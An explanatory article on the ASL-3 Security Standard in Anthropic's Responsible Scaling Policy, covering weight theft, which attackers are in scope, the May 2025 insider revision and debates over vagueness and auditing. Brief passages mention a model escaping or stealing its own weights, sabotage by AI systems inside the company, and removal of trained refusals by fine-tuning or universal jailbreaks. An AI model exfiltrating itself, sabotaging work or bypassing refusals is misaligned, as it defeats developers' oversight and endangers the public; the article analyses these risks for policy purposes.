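# The ASL-3 Security Standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024

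## What is the ASL-3 Security Standard, and when did it apply?

The ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard is the level of protection against theft that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, promised in October 2024 for the weights of any of its models with certain dangerous capabilities. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run or retrain the model without the developer's safeguards. The standard first appeared in version 2.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary public policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026.

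### Why stolen weights matter

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it, which is far cheaper. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent for each thousand tokens (words or parts of words) that a finished model processes. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND thought that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

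Theft also takes the model out of its developer's control. While Anthropic hosts a model, it can train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for misuse and restrict access. A thief who runs the weights on other computers avoids the monitoring and the access restrictions. The refusals remain, because they are trained into the weights, but they are easy to remove. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) judged that fine-tuning (brief retraining on new examples) could almost certainly remove them for less than 1% of the model's original training cost. The company therefore decided to judge a model's danger by its underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not the model would cooperate with a harmful request.

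Continuous access to a model matters more here than any single answer. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on how the company put the standard into practice, explains that AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction mostly by helping with long processes over many exchanges. A thief running a stolen copy on their own machines could get that continuous help, and nobody could interrupt it.

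The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither count would include thefts that a company hid or never noticed. The case for the standard therefore depends much more on what a thief could do with the weights than on a record of thefts.

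### The change of October 2024

Anthropic's first RSP took effect in September 2023. The company loosely modelled the policy's numbered levels on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous biological materials. Anthropic was concerned about AI models directly causing catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

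In that first version, "ASL-3" could refer to either a model or a set of safeguards. Since October 15, 2024, when version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect, the term has covered only the safeguards. A model now operates under an ASL Standard, which is a set of technical and operational safeguards. The change was smaller than it sounds, because a 2023 footnote already gave the safeguards as the term's primary meaning and allowed its use for models as a colloquial convenience.

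The October 2024 policy defines the trigger for stronger safeguards separately from the safeguards themselves. The trigger is a Capability Threshold, a level of AI ability stated in advance. The Required Safeguards are the ASL Standards that Anthropic must meet once a model reaches that threshold. Each ASL Standard consists of a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft and tampering. A threshold can require one without the other, whereas the 2023 policy bundled them together.

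*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described ASL-2, the standard under which all of Anthropic's models then operated, as current industry best practice. ASL-2 security means a system that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers. The stricter ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", chiefly attempts by non-state groups, and to argue under four criteria that it meets this standard.

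### Two thresholds and a checkpoint

One threshold in version 2.0 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic reasoned that this ability would greatly increase the number of people who could cause such damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset it. A model that crosses this threshold must meet both the ASL-3 Security Standard and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

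To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, staff compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. They assume the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The fixed date stops the baseline from rising with each new generation of models. Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it did not know how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of specific capabilities of concern, which it treats as sensitive and planned to share with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An outsider cannot tell from the policy alone whether a given model has crossed the threshold.

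A model crosses the threshold for autonomous AI research and development if it can do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or if it can bring about a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of AI capability. Anthropic quantified this acceleration using a measure called effective compute. A tenfold increase in effective compute means that a model's performance has improved as much as it would have from ten times the computing power in training, whether the gain came from more hardware or better methods.

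Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. It multiplied annual growth factors of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. Two years of such progress in one year would count as dramatic acceleration, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. With a factor of 2, the threshold would have been about 550-fold.

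For this threshold, the ASL-3 Security Standard is a minimum, and Anthropic expected to require a higher standard that could stop state attackers. Anthropic did not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. In an early sketch in its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that the weights of a model that can do AI research would massively boost a malicious AI programme, which helps explain the emphasis on security. Anthropic also put sophisticated cyberattacks under continuing study but set no threshold for them, partly because the same skills might help defenders.

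Anthropic set a checkpoint well short of automated research. A model reaches it when it can independently carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic considers the AI research threshold ruled out for any model below the checkpoint. Once a model reaches it, the company will test for the full threshold, specify the safeguards for AI research in more detail and report on its progress.

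The wording on security is softer. By the time a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic would therefore not break its commitment if a model passed the checkpoint while the company was still working towards the standard.

Under version 1.0, similar abilities had been enough to classify a model as ASL-3, with all the requirements that followed. The threshold was success at half of a set of tasks in autonomous replication (broadly, gathering resources and surviving without human help). Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level made ASL-3 necessary.

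### From assessment to approval

To decide whether a model needs full testing, Anthropic staff check whether it is "notably more capable" than the last one they tested fully, which means either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, can also order full testing. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, took over that post when version 2.0 came out.

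In the full assessment, the company must show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible techniques for improving finished models. Staff map the likely routes to harm, test the model's abilities along them and informally forecast what the next round of testing might find. They test versions of the model without trained refusals, because an attacker might bypass the refusals or steal the weights. They also leave a margin for improvements a thief might make to a stolen copy in the following months. The company compiles the findings in a Capability Report, and the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

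If Anthropic does not show that a model is below the capability threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it, even without proof that the model is dangerous. Anthropic first activated the standard on this basis, as a precaution, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Staff then raise the protection to ASL-3 while testing the model again to confirm that it does not need ASL-4. They write a Safeguards Report for each required standard, documenting the measures and arguing that they meet the standard. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer also make the final decision on this report. Before going ahead, they must share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. They must also revisit and re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

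The board and the trust are notified, but version 2.0 gives neither a vote on an individual model. Anthropic generally uses feedback from internal and external experts to improve later assessments, though on high-stakes issues the two officers will "likely" seek it before they decide. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the safeguards were good enough. The judgement that the weights are safe therefore rests with two people at the company that wants to use the model. Anthropic did promise to notify a US government body whenever a model needed more than ASL-2, and to publish summaries of its reports when it deployed a model.

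### If the safeguards are not ready

If Anthropic finds that a model needs the ASL-3 Security Standard before the required measures are in place, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve an interim measure that is faster or simpler but gives the same level of assurance. They share the plan with the board and the trust. Anthropic gives the example of keeping the model's weights on a single-purpose, isolated network that meets the standard.

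If no interim measure is adequate, Anthropic will delete the weights. Deletion would be expensive, and Anthropic expected to need it rarely because interim measures were available. The credibility of the threat therefore depends on the two officers' willingness to reject an inadequate interim measure.

Anthropic will also not train other models with comparable or greater capabilities until it meets the standard. Staff track each new model's effective compute during pretraining, the main phase of training, and pause when it matches that of the model in question. Training can resume once the Security Standard is in place and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient for the model. The Deployment Standard does not have to be in place before training resumes, presumably because a model in training has no outside users.

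Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and so creates a serious risk for the world. The reasoning is that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

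Version 1.0, from 2023, was stricter about timing and committed Anthropic to having the ASL-3 security measures in place before it trained an ASL-3 model at all. Staff would test models during training at every fourfold increase in effective compute, using tests meant to give early warning, with a planned sixfold safety margin. If a test gave a warning and the measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were in place or closer analysis showed that the test was too conservative. If a model passed the ASL-3 threshold during training despite these precautions, Anthropic would treat this as a failure of the scheme, immediately lock down access to the model's weights, and consider deleting them.

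Under version 2.0, the first model to need the standard may already be fully trained when the duty to protect it begins, and the pause applies to later models of equal or greater strength. Interim measures should cover the gap. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step when a model is just below a threshold. Even so, dangerous weights may exist before the full standard protects them, which the earlier policy aimed to prevent. How well the earlier policy would have worked depended on the tests, especially the sixfold margin. Anthropic dropped that margin in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not yet mature enough to show how large it should be.

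## Which attackers did it have to stop, and which did it leave out?

How much the ASL-3 Security Standard demands depends on whom Anthropic has to keep out. In the October 2024 policy, Anthropic listed the groups it considered in scope, meaning that it must be highly protected against them:

- hacktivists, who break into computers for political ends
- criminal hacker groups
- organised cybercrime groups
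- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- Anthropic's own employees
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

It put two kinds of attacker out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through a novel attack chain (a new sequence of exploits built for one target) or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build novel attack chains from zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker

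In a footnote to the entry on employees, Anthropic promised robust controls against "most insider risk" but left out "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee whom a government has recruited or coerced. It also promised to strengthen these protections as it prepared for ASL-4.

The standard covers a government's mass phishing campaign but excludes the ten or so non-state groups, so Anthropic's executive summary is wrong to shorten the scope to protection against "non-state attackers". The scope depends more on how much skill and effort an attacker devotes to Anthropic in particular than on whether the attacker is a state. Anthropic did not name the ten groups or explain how it counted them, so an outsider cannot check whether a given gang is among them.

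### What changed from 2023

Version 1.0 of the policy already had the exception for the ten groups. It counted hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies as non-state attackers, but a footnote excluded about ten groups with state-level resources or backing. The 2024 wording adds that these groups can build zero-day attack chains. The number stayed the same, so the new wording probably describes the same groups more fully.

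In 2023 Anthropic committed to security that non-state attackers were unlikely to defeat and that advanced attackers, such as states, could not defeat "without significant expense". In 2024 it dropped the part about advanced attackers and put targeted state attacks out of scope. The changelog describes this as clarifying which attackers are in and out of scope, which understates the change, because Anthropic removed a commitment.

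It is debatable how much protection was lost when Anthropic dropped the 2023 clause. Anthropic never put a figure on "significant expense", and a sum that would deter a criminal gang is trivial to a large intelligence agency, so the company could have claimed that almost any competent security met the test. Still, the clause gave a reviewer something to check. If hired testers acting as a state had copied the weights at little expense, Anthropic would have broken its 2023 promise, whereas under the 2024 lists it could class the same attack as out of scope. Many controls against criminal gangs also make theft more expensive for states, so some protection remains, but Anthropic no longer has a duty to keep that expense high.

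Employees are the most important addition to the list of attackers. The 2023 definition of non-state attackers does not mention them, although Anthropic did include insider-threat programmes among its security measures. From October 2024, Anthropic had to show that it was highly protected against them. It also had to resist untargeted state campaigns as firmly as it resisted criminals, whereas before it only had to make those campaigns expensive. Naming hacktivists and organised crime added little, since "hacker groups" already covered them.

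The 2023 policy also had a broader aim, which it called containment. This covered the risks of merely possessing a powerful model, including the risk that the model escapes by itself during internal use. In 2024 Anthropic replaced containment with security, which it defined as protection from "malicious actors". The model itself is on neither the list of attackers the standard had to stop nor the list of those it left out. This made little practical difference for ASL-3, because Anthropic had already judged in 2023 that a model at this level was unlikely to get past even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights, and unlikely to persist in the real world. It saw only a small risk that a stolen copy might later survive and spread if techniques for improving finished models advanced.

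Anthropic moved the question of whether a model might pursue misaligned goals to another part of the 2024 policy. It expected to require a strong argument about this risk, separate from the Security Standard, for the AI research threshold.

### The scope on RAND's scale

Anthropic lists RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights among the guidance it would follow where appropriate. The report ranks attacks on a five-step scale of "operational capacity" (OC). OC1 covers amateur attempts, and OC2 covers professional but opportunistic efforts. OC3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, which RAND pictured as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading cyber powers, on the order of 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million and a state's infrastructure. OC5 covers the highest-priority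 operations of the most capable states. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these steps.

The October 2024 scope is close to RAND's OC3. It covers criminal syndicates, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the targeted state operations that begin at OC4. Anthropic's list also includes untargeted state campaigns, but these do not raise the standard above OC3, because RAND ranks operations rather than the organisations behind them, and a mass phishing campaign is a fairly weak attack whoever runs it. The 2023 clause on expense had extended the scope slightly into OC4.

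### Does the reason for leaving states out hold?

Anthropic justified excluding these groups by writing that further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. It meant the follow-up assessment for ASL-4, but in October 2024 it had not yet defined the thresholds that assessment would test against. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for weapons, which a model crosses if it can substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic defined this as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

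For weapons, the reasoning is fairly convincing. The ASL-3 threshold concerns help for beginners, and a government that can mount a targeted zero-day attack can usually hire trained chemists and biologists, so it would gain little from such help. The argument is weaker for the ten non-state groups, because Anthropic singled them out for their resources and hacking skill, and a group can be excellent at breaking into networks but know nothing about pathogens. The March 2025 test would not necessarily cover such a group, since it concerns states that already have relevant experts.

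Leaving out states is harder to justify for models that can do AI research, because a state with its own AI programme would benefit from stealing one. Anthropic partly acknowledged this in 2024, when it expected the AI research threshold to require a higher security standard. In March 2025 it split that threshold in two. A model that can automate the work of an entry-level researcher needs only the ASL-3 Security Standard, and protection against states begins with a model that can dramatically accelerate AI progress.

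Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that ASL-3 security must therefore suffice for every model between those two points. He guessed that a model just past the lower threshold might speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.5, and that Anthropic might not require ASL-4 until the speed-up was about fivefold. His argument doesn't depend on the exact figures, because the weights become steadily more valuable to a rival programme across that range while the required protection stays the same.

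Anthropic's reason for excluding states covers only the harm that the thief can do directly. A state could give the stolen weights to an armed group it sponsors, or lose them to a second thief, and the model would then reach the people the ASL-3 standard is meant to keep it from. Testing how much a model helps a state would not reveal this risk. A state does have good reasons to keep stolen weights to itself, because they are more valuable while no one else has them and because publishing them might expose the theft. The weights may therefore be unlikely to spread this way, but the exclusion depends on that probability being low, and Anthropic gave no estimate of it.

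### Six cases

The table sorts particular attackers by the policy's lists, which don't clearly settle every case. The right-hand column applies version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025 and narrowed the promise on insiders.

| Attacker | October 2024 (version 2.0) | May 2025 (version 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| A ransomware gang | In scope | In scope |
| A disgruntled engineer acting alone | In scope | Out of scope if the engineer has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights |
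| A state's mass phishing campaign | In scope | In scope |
| The same state's targeted zero-day attack | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| An employee recruited by a state | Out of scope if highly sophisticated, otherwise unclear | Out of scope |
| A cloud provider's staff | Not on either list by name | Disputed |

The ransomware gang is easy to classify unless it is one of the ten unnamed groups. The two state attacks are harder to classify in practice because one can turn into the other. Suppose a phishing email sent to thousands of companies happens to capture an Anthropic employee's password. The operators notice, and specialists take over with tools made for Anthropic's network. The attack was in scope until the specialists took over, and Anthropic wrote no rule for such a change. A sensible reading is that the standard must at least stop the initial phishing.

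The 2024 policy is inconsistent about employees recruited by a foreign state. The main list excludes any state programme that targets Anthropic through "insider compromise", but the footnote excludes only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised. An ordinary employee who takes a bribe from a foreign government is therefore out of scope under the list but apparently in scope under the footnote. If a criminal gang pays the bribe, neither exclusion applies, and Anthropic must be protected against that employee.

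### The insider change of May 2025

Version 2.2 removed that mismatch by excluding more people. Anthropic now promised controls against "basic insider risk" and put all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders out of scope. Insiders are sophisticated if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access, and basic if they have neither. Skill doesn't affect the classification, so a junior engineer who can request an hour's access counts as sophisticated.

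Anthropic called this a minor revision. That depends on how many employees can request access, which outsiders do not know. The non-binding security plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 suggest that the number could be large relative to the staff who work on models. The company intended to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access, granted after a colleague's approval and a stated justification. If it did so, employees who work with the weights normally request temporary access, and the exclusion covers nearly all of them. The same plans show that Anthropic was building controls against these insiders. It can keep those controls after the revision, but it no longer has to show that they are strong enough.

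Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold. For weapons, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It held that a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's refusals across many requests, is more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees who could steal the weights do not change the risk much. For AI research, it argued that the main threat is sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally does not depend on theft.

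The weapons argument compares how likely a jailbreak and a theft of the weights are, but not how long their effects last. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but it cannot recall weights once they are on the internet, and a single employee could put them there. The argument about AI research fits awkwardly with the rest of version 2.2, which still requires the ASL-3 Security Standard for a model that can automate an entry-level researcher. If the risk of theft justifies the standard for that model, it is hard to see why the standard should not have to stop the people best placed to steal it.

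Greenblatt raised a related objection about weapons, that thieves may want the weights for commercial or other reasons and the model could then spread widely regardless of what the first thief intended. He also doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised crime while leaving these insiders out, because criminals typically hack an employee and use that employee's access. A gang with a stolen login is still in scope under the lists, but the network receives the same commands from the same account whether the employee or the gang is typing. Anthropic must therefore either defend against much of what a sophisticated insider could do or rely on catching the gang before it takes over the account.

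The timing also drew criticism, because Anthropic made the change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standards. Greenblatt suspected that the company's security met the new requirement but not the old one. He acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that satisfied the old wording but were too burdensome to keep, and no public evidence shows which explanation is right.

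Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this policy, recalled in February 2026 that staff had been confused about the standard's aim. Some believed it was meant to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others believed it did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky thought the stricter aim was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the looser one even without some of the controls it had worked hardest on. His account makes the revision look like more than a small correction, because for at least some staff the excluded insiders had been the hardest part of the standard.

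### Staff of cloud providers

Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose employees are neither Anthropic's staff nor ordinary outsiders. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably not keeping its promise to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. He inferred from the many regions where customers can use Claude that copies of the weights sit in ordinary commercial data centres. He argued that a senior executive at one of the three companies could order a team to take them, and that the team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choosing. In his view, a competent team with unlimited physical access to that machine could extract the weights without much difficulty.

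He also argued that the exception for ten non-state groups could not cover these companies. The attack would need neither a state's backing nor a zero-day. And if Amazon and Google are capable enough to count among those groups, it is hard to keep the total near ten. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy.

Habryka thought there was only about a 6% chance that, within a year, any of the three would consider trying to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk. He complained that Anthropic was not doing what it had promised, though he did not think its arrangements were especially reckless. The weakest part of his case is his inference about what happens inside the data centres, which he could not inspect.

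Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Karnofsky instead said that the scenario was out of scope because of the May 2025 revision. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, including a partner's staff, and cited guidance on insider threats from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams to steal from their partners, and said his main worry at this level of capability was individual terrorists or small groups. The two replies are compatible if Anthropic applies the same standard in the cloud as in its own systems and that standard doesn't cover attacks by the people Habryka had in mind.

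The policy's wording supports Habryka's reading. In version 2.2, the footnote on insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", which a reader would not expect to include an Amazon executive. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which could include someone who maintains the machines but has no permission to access the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the text was worded that way. He said he would press for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the point.

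## What replaced the list of security measures, and was the flexibility justified?

In 2023, Anthropic committed to particular kinds of security measures. In October 2024, it committed instead to being highly protected against the attackers in scope, and to four criteria for arguing that it had achieved this.

### The themes of 2023

In an appendix to the 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to eight "security themes" for ASL-3, on top of everything it required for ASL-2:

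- **Software:** a strict inventory of all components, a secure build process and cryptographic signatures on deployed code
- **Hardware:** security-minded manufacturers, and centralised, restricted storage for sensitive weights
- **Physical security:** sweeps of the premises for intrusions, and hardened servers and devices
- **Segmentation:** internal barriers that limit how far an attack can spread, with staff using the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them
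- **Monitoring:** automated and manual checks for break-ins, and a limit on inferences (runs of the model) for each set of credentials
- **Organisational policy:** security rules built into code, so that they depend less on staff following them by hand
- **People:** insider-threat programmes with multi-party controls, under which no one can take a sensitive step alone, and computers that run only allowed software
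- **Testing and capacity:** penetration testing, a dedicated red team that attacks the company's own systems, and honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder

An inspector could easily check some of these measures, such as whether staff can download the weights. Others were vague, since Anthropic gave no number for the inference limit and wanted segmentation "to a high threshold" without saying how high.

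Anthropic described the themes as a high-level summary and promised that once RAND's report on securing model weights came out, which happened in May 2024, it would publish a fuller list of the measures it had implemented. Zach Stein-Perlman, who then ran AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, pointed out in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) that the list never appeared.

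### The criteria of 2024

The new criteria cover threat modelling, security frameworks, audits and third-party environments, and the frameworks criterion has five parts. For several of them, Anthropic states a requirement and then adds what it "expects" the work to include. The table separates the requirements from the expectations.

| Criterion | What Anthropic must show | What it only expects |
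|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Best practice in linking threats, sensitive assets and routes of attack, with plans for revising the analysis | – |
| Frameworks: perimeters and access | Strong barriers around sensitive assets | Physical security, encryption, and minimal, monitored access to weights |
| Frameworks: lifecycle | Only trusted code and hardware in the systems used to develop models | Software inventory, supply-chain security, control over which programs can run |
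| Frameworks: monitoring | Effective monitoring, tests for vulnerabilities and traps for attackers | Patching, log management, deception techniques |
| Frameworks: resourcing | Sufficient investment in security | Roughly 5–10% of employees in security or related work |
| Frameworks: existing guidance | Alignment with published guidance "where appropriate" | – |
| Audits | Plans to audit the security programme and report the findings to management | Independent checks of the threat model, sample audits of controls, regular testing by renowned outside experts |
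| Third-party environments | Documents explaining how models meet the other criteria on a partner's systems | – |

For threat modelling, Anthropic gives the example of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used. Staff might trace how a criminal gang could steal an employee's password, gain access to a more privileged account, find the weights and copy them out. Staff could then match a control to each step. This is more useful than a general list of measures because it shows which steps still have no control.

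The difference between what Anthropic must do and what it expects to do matters most for audits. Read literally, the criterion requires Anthropic only to develop plans for an audit. Anthropic expects independent testing, but could drop it without breaking its commitment. The ASL-2 Security Standard still contains most of its 2023 list, including "mandatory external reviews", so its wording on audits is firmer than that of the ASL-3 standard, which is meant to be stricter. Anthropic no longer says that the ASL-3 measures add to the ASL-2 ones, though it probably still assumes they do.

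The staffing figure added little to what Anthropic was already doing. In May 2024, when all its models were still under ASL-2, Anthropic reported that around 8% of its employees worked in security-related areas, and it expected that share to grow. It could have cut the share to 5% and stayed within the range it expected for ASL-3. The percentage is also a poor measure of capacity at a fast-growing company, where the same share can mean twice as many people a year later.

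The policy lists guidance to follow "where appropriate", ranging from RAND's report to SOC 2, a common type of audit report on a company's controls. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post called the list a grab bag and thought SOC 2 didn't belong beside NIST 800-53, a much more demanding US government catalogue of controls. The criticism is fair, because SOC 2 was already among the ASL-2 measures.

The rules on partners also changed. The 2023 policy required contracts with companies that distribute Anthropic's models to bind those companies to the same or similar safety measures, including security. The 2024 policy requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the criteria on a partner's systems, and the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy.

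### Why Anthropic dropped the list

In the changelog, Anthropic called the new requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". It wanted to adapt its safeguards more easily as it learned more about the risks and the possible defences. It also drew on safety cases, the structured arguments that developers in other high-risk industries make to show that a system is safe enough to operate.

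"Outcome-focused" describes the Security Standard's overall aim better than its criteria, which mostly concern analysis, planning and documentation. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard has a criterion closer to an outcome, since it requires Anthropic to conduct tests demonstrating that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from the model. The Security Standard has no equivalent requirement to show that a skilled team tried to steal the weights and failed.

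Anthropic also said it had learned from its first year under the policy to build in more flexibility. The four shortfalls it reported from that year all concerned model testing, such as a round of evaluations that finished three days late. It gave no example of a security measure that had turned out to be wasteful or outdated. None of its models had yet needed ASL-3, so it had little experience of how the security list would work as a binding requirement. The argument for replacing the list therefore rested mostly on prediction.

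### What happened to three of the old measures

On the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic published a non-binding plan of 17 security controls for ASL-3, many of which it already had. Several resemble the 2023 themes, including software inventories, sweeps of the premises and research tools that give staff no direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned central storage of security logs, an Executive Risk Council to oversee security, and a rule that its security team must review infrastructure changes.

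The standard still includes honeypots, though it describes them in more general terms. Anthropic must lay "traps for potential attackers" and expects to use deception techniques. The plan was more specific and proposed fake model weights as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a fake file, so an attempt to open one strongly suggests an intruder or a dishonest employee.

Multi-party control remained only in the plan. In 2023 Anthropic had promised it for insider-threat programmes in general, without mentioning access to weights. The plan applied it directly to the weights and added mandatory code review. The new version is more useful, but it is less binding because the standard requires Anthropic to show only that it has strong access controls, and Anthropic can choose which ones.

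The limit on inferences per credential appears in neither document. Anthropic hadn't explained its purpose, but such a limit would make distillation harder. In distillation, someone collects many of a model's answers and trains another model to imitate it, without needing the weights. Anthropic removed protection against distillation from ASL-2 in 2024 because it judged that those models were not yet dangerous enough, but said that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. The ASL-3 Security Standard applies to those more capable models but doesn't mention distillation. Anthropic may still limit each customer's use of a model, but the standard doesn't require it to.

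### Was the new standard too vague?

Stein-Perlman's first reaction was that Anthropic had abandoned various specifics and that the result was "just too vague". He thought it read more like a discussion of security themes than a commitment to take particular steps once a model became dangerous. He also thought it was far from passing the "LeCun test", proposed by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman. Under this test, a policy should work even if another company adopts it and puts someone in charge who dismisses the risks, as the AI scientist Yann LeCun does. The policy should still make that company behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious.

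Ryan Greenblatt agreed that Anthropic had dropped specifics, but he thought the new standard was much more precise on the most important points: which attackers the company had to stop, and how it should model threats and validate its defences. He still thought the standard would fail the LeCun test, because its guidance on auditing was not precise enough.

Stein-Perlman then changed his mind. He would have liked firm commitments to particular measures, but he accepted that nobody yet knew which measures would be best and that committing to specific ones would waste resources. He now preferred commitments about how Anthropic would choose and justify its safeguards, and added that strong commitments of this kind need external auditing.

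SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, called the update a step backwards. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objected that Anthropic had replaced concrete measures with objectives and promised to prove later that it had met them, which amounted to asking the public to trust it. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company's risk management matured. His most persuasive point was that if a company can loosen a demanding promise before it is tested, outsiders have less reason to rely on the next one.

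His description of the old policy was too generous, at least on security. Another participant in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post went through SaferAI's claims and denied that the ASL-3 Security Standard had become weaker, but called both versions "quite vague". This is hard to dispute for the old list, which left its inference limit and its threshold for segmentation unspecified. But the list had one advantage over the new criteria, because an employee or inspector could have found that a named measure, such as a honeypot, was missing without judging the company's security as a whole.

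Greenblatt's point about attackers also looks weaker in hindsight, because even the more precise list left Anthropic's own staff confused about insiders, one of the most expensive threats to defend against.

### Who would check?

Auditing became the main point of disagreement because Anthropic's new promise was hard for outsiders to check. A reviewer needs security expertise and access to confidential systems to judge whether a company is "highly protected" against organised crime. Without such a review, the public has only the company's own argument, which the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve. A commenter on *Anthropic's Updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a second LessWrong discussion, objected that a CEO has a huge incentive to deploy models because holding back might jeopardise the company.

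Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic replied to Stein-Perlman that he knew of no third party able to perform such an audit. He called third-party auditing "a fabricated option" for now, meaning one that sounds available but isn't. He also noted that Anthropic had promised to seek outside experts' feedback on its reports and was funding new evaluators.

He cited as evidence METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), METR stated that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Its work on them had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and it had no right or responsibility to disclose what it found.

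Stein-Perlman thought this evidence supported the opposite conclusion. METR had lacked access and the freedom to publish, and Anthropic could offer both. He added that an audit could examine security as well as a model's capabilities.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, took a position between the two. She confirmed that METR had limited capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice. But she thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. METR could already do less intensive work, such as reviewing a draft policy, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing an employee inside a company to observe. She considered it misleading to conclude that Anthropic would love more oversight but nobody could provide it.

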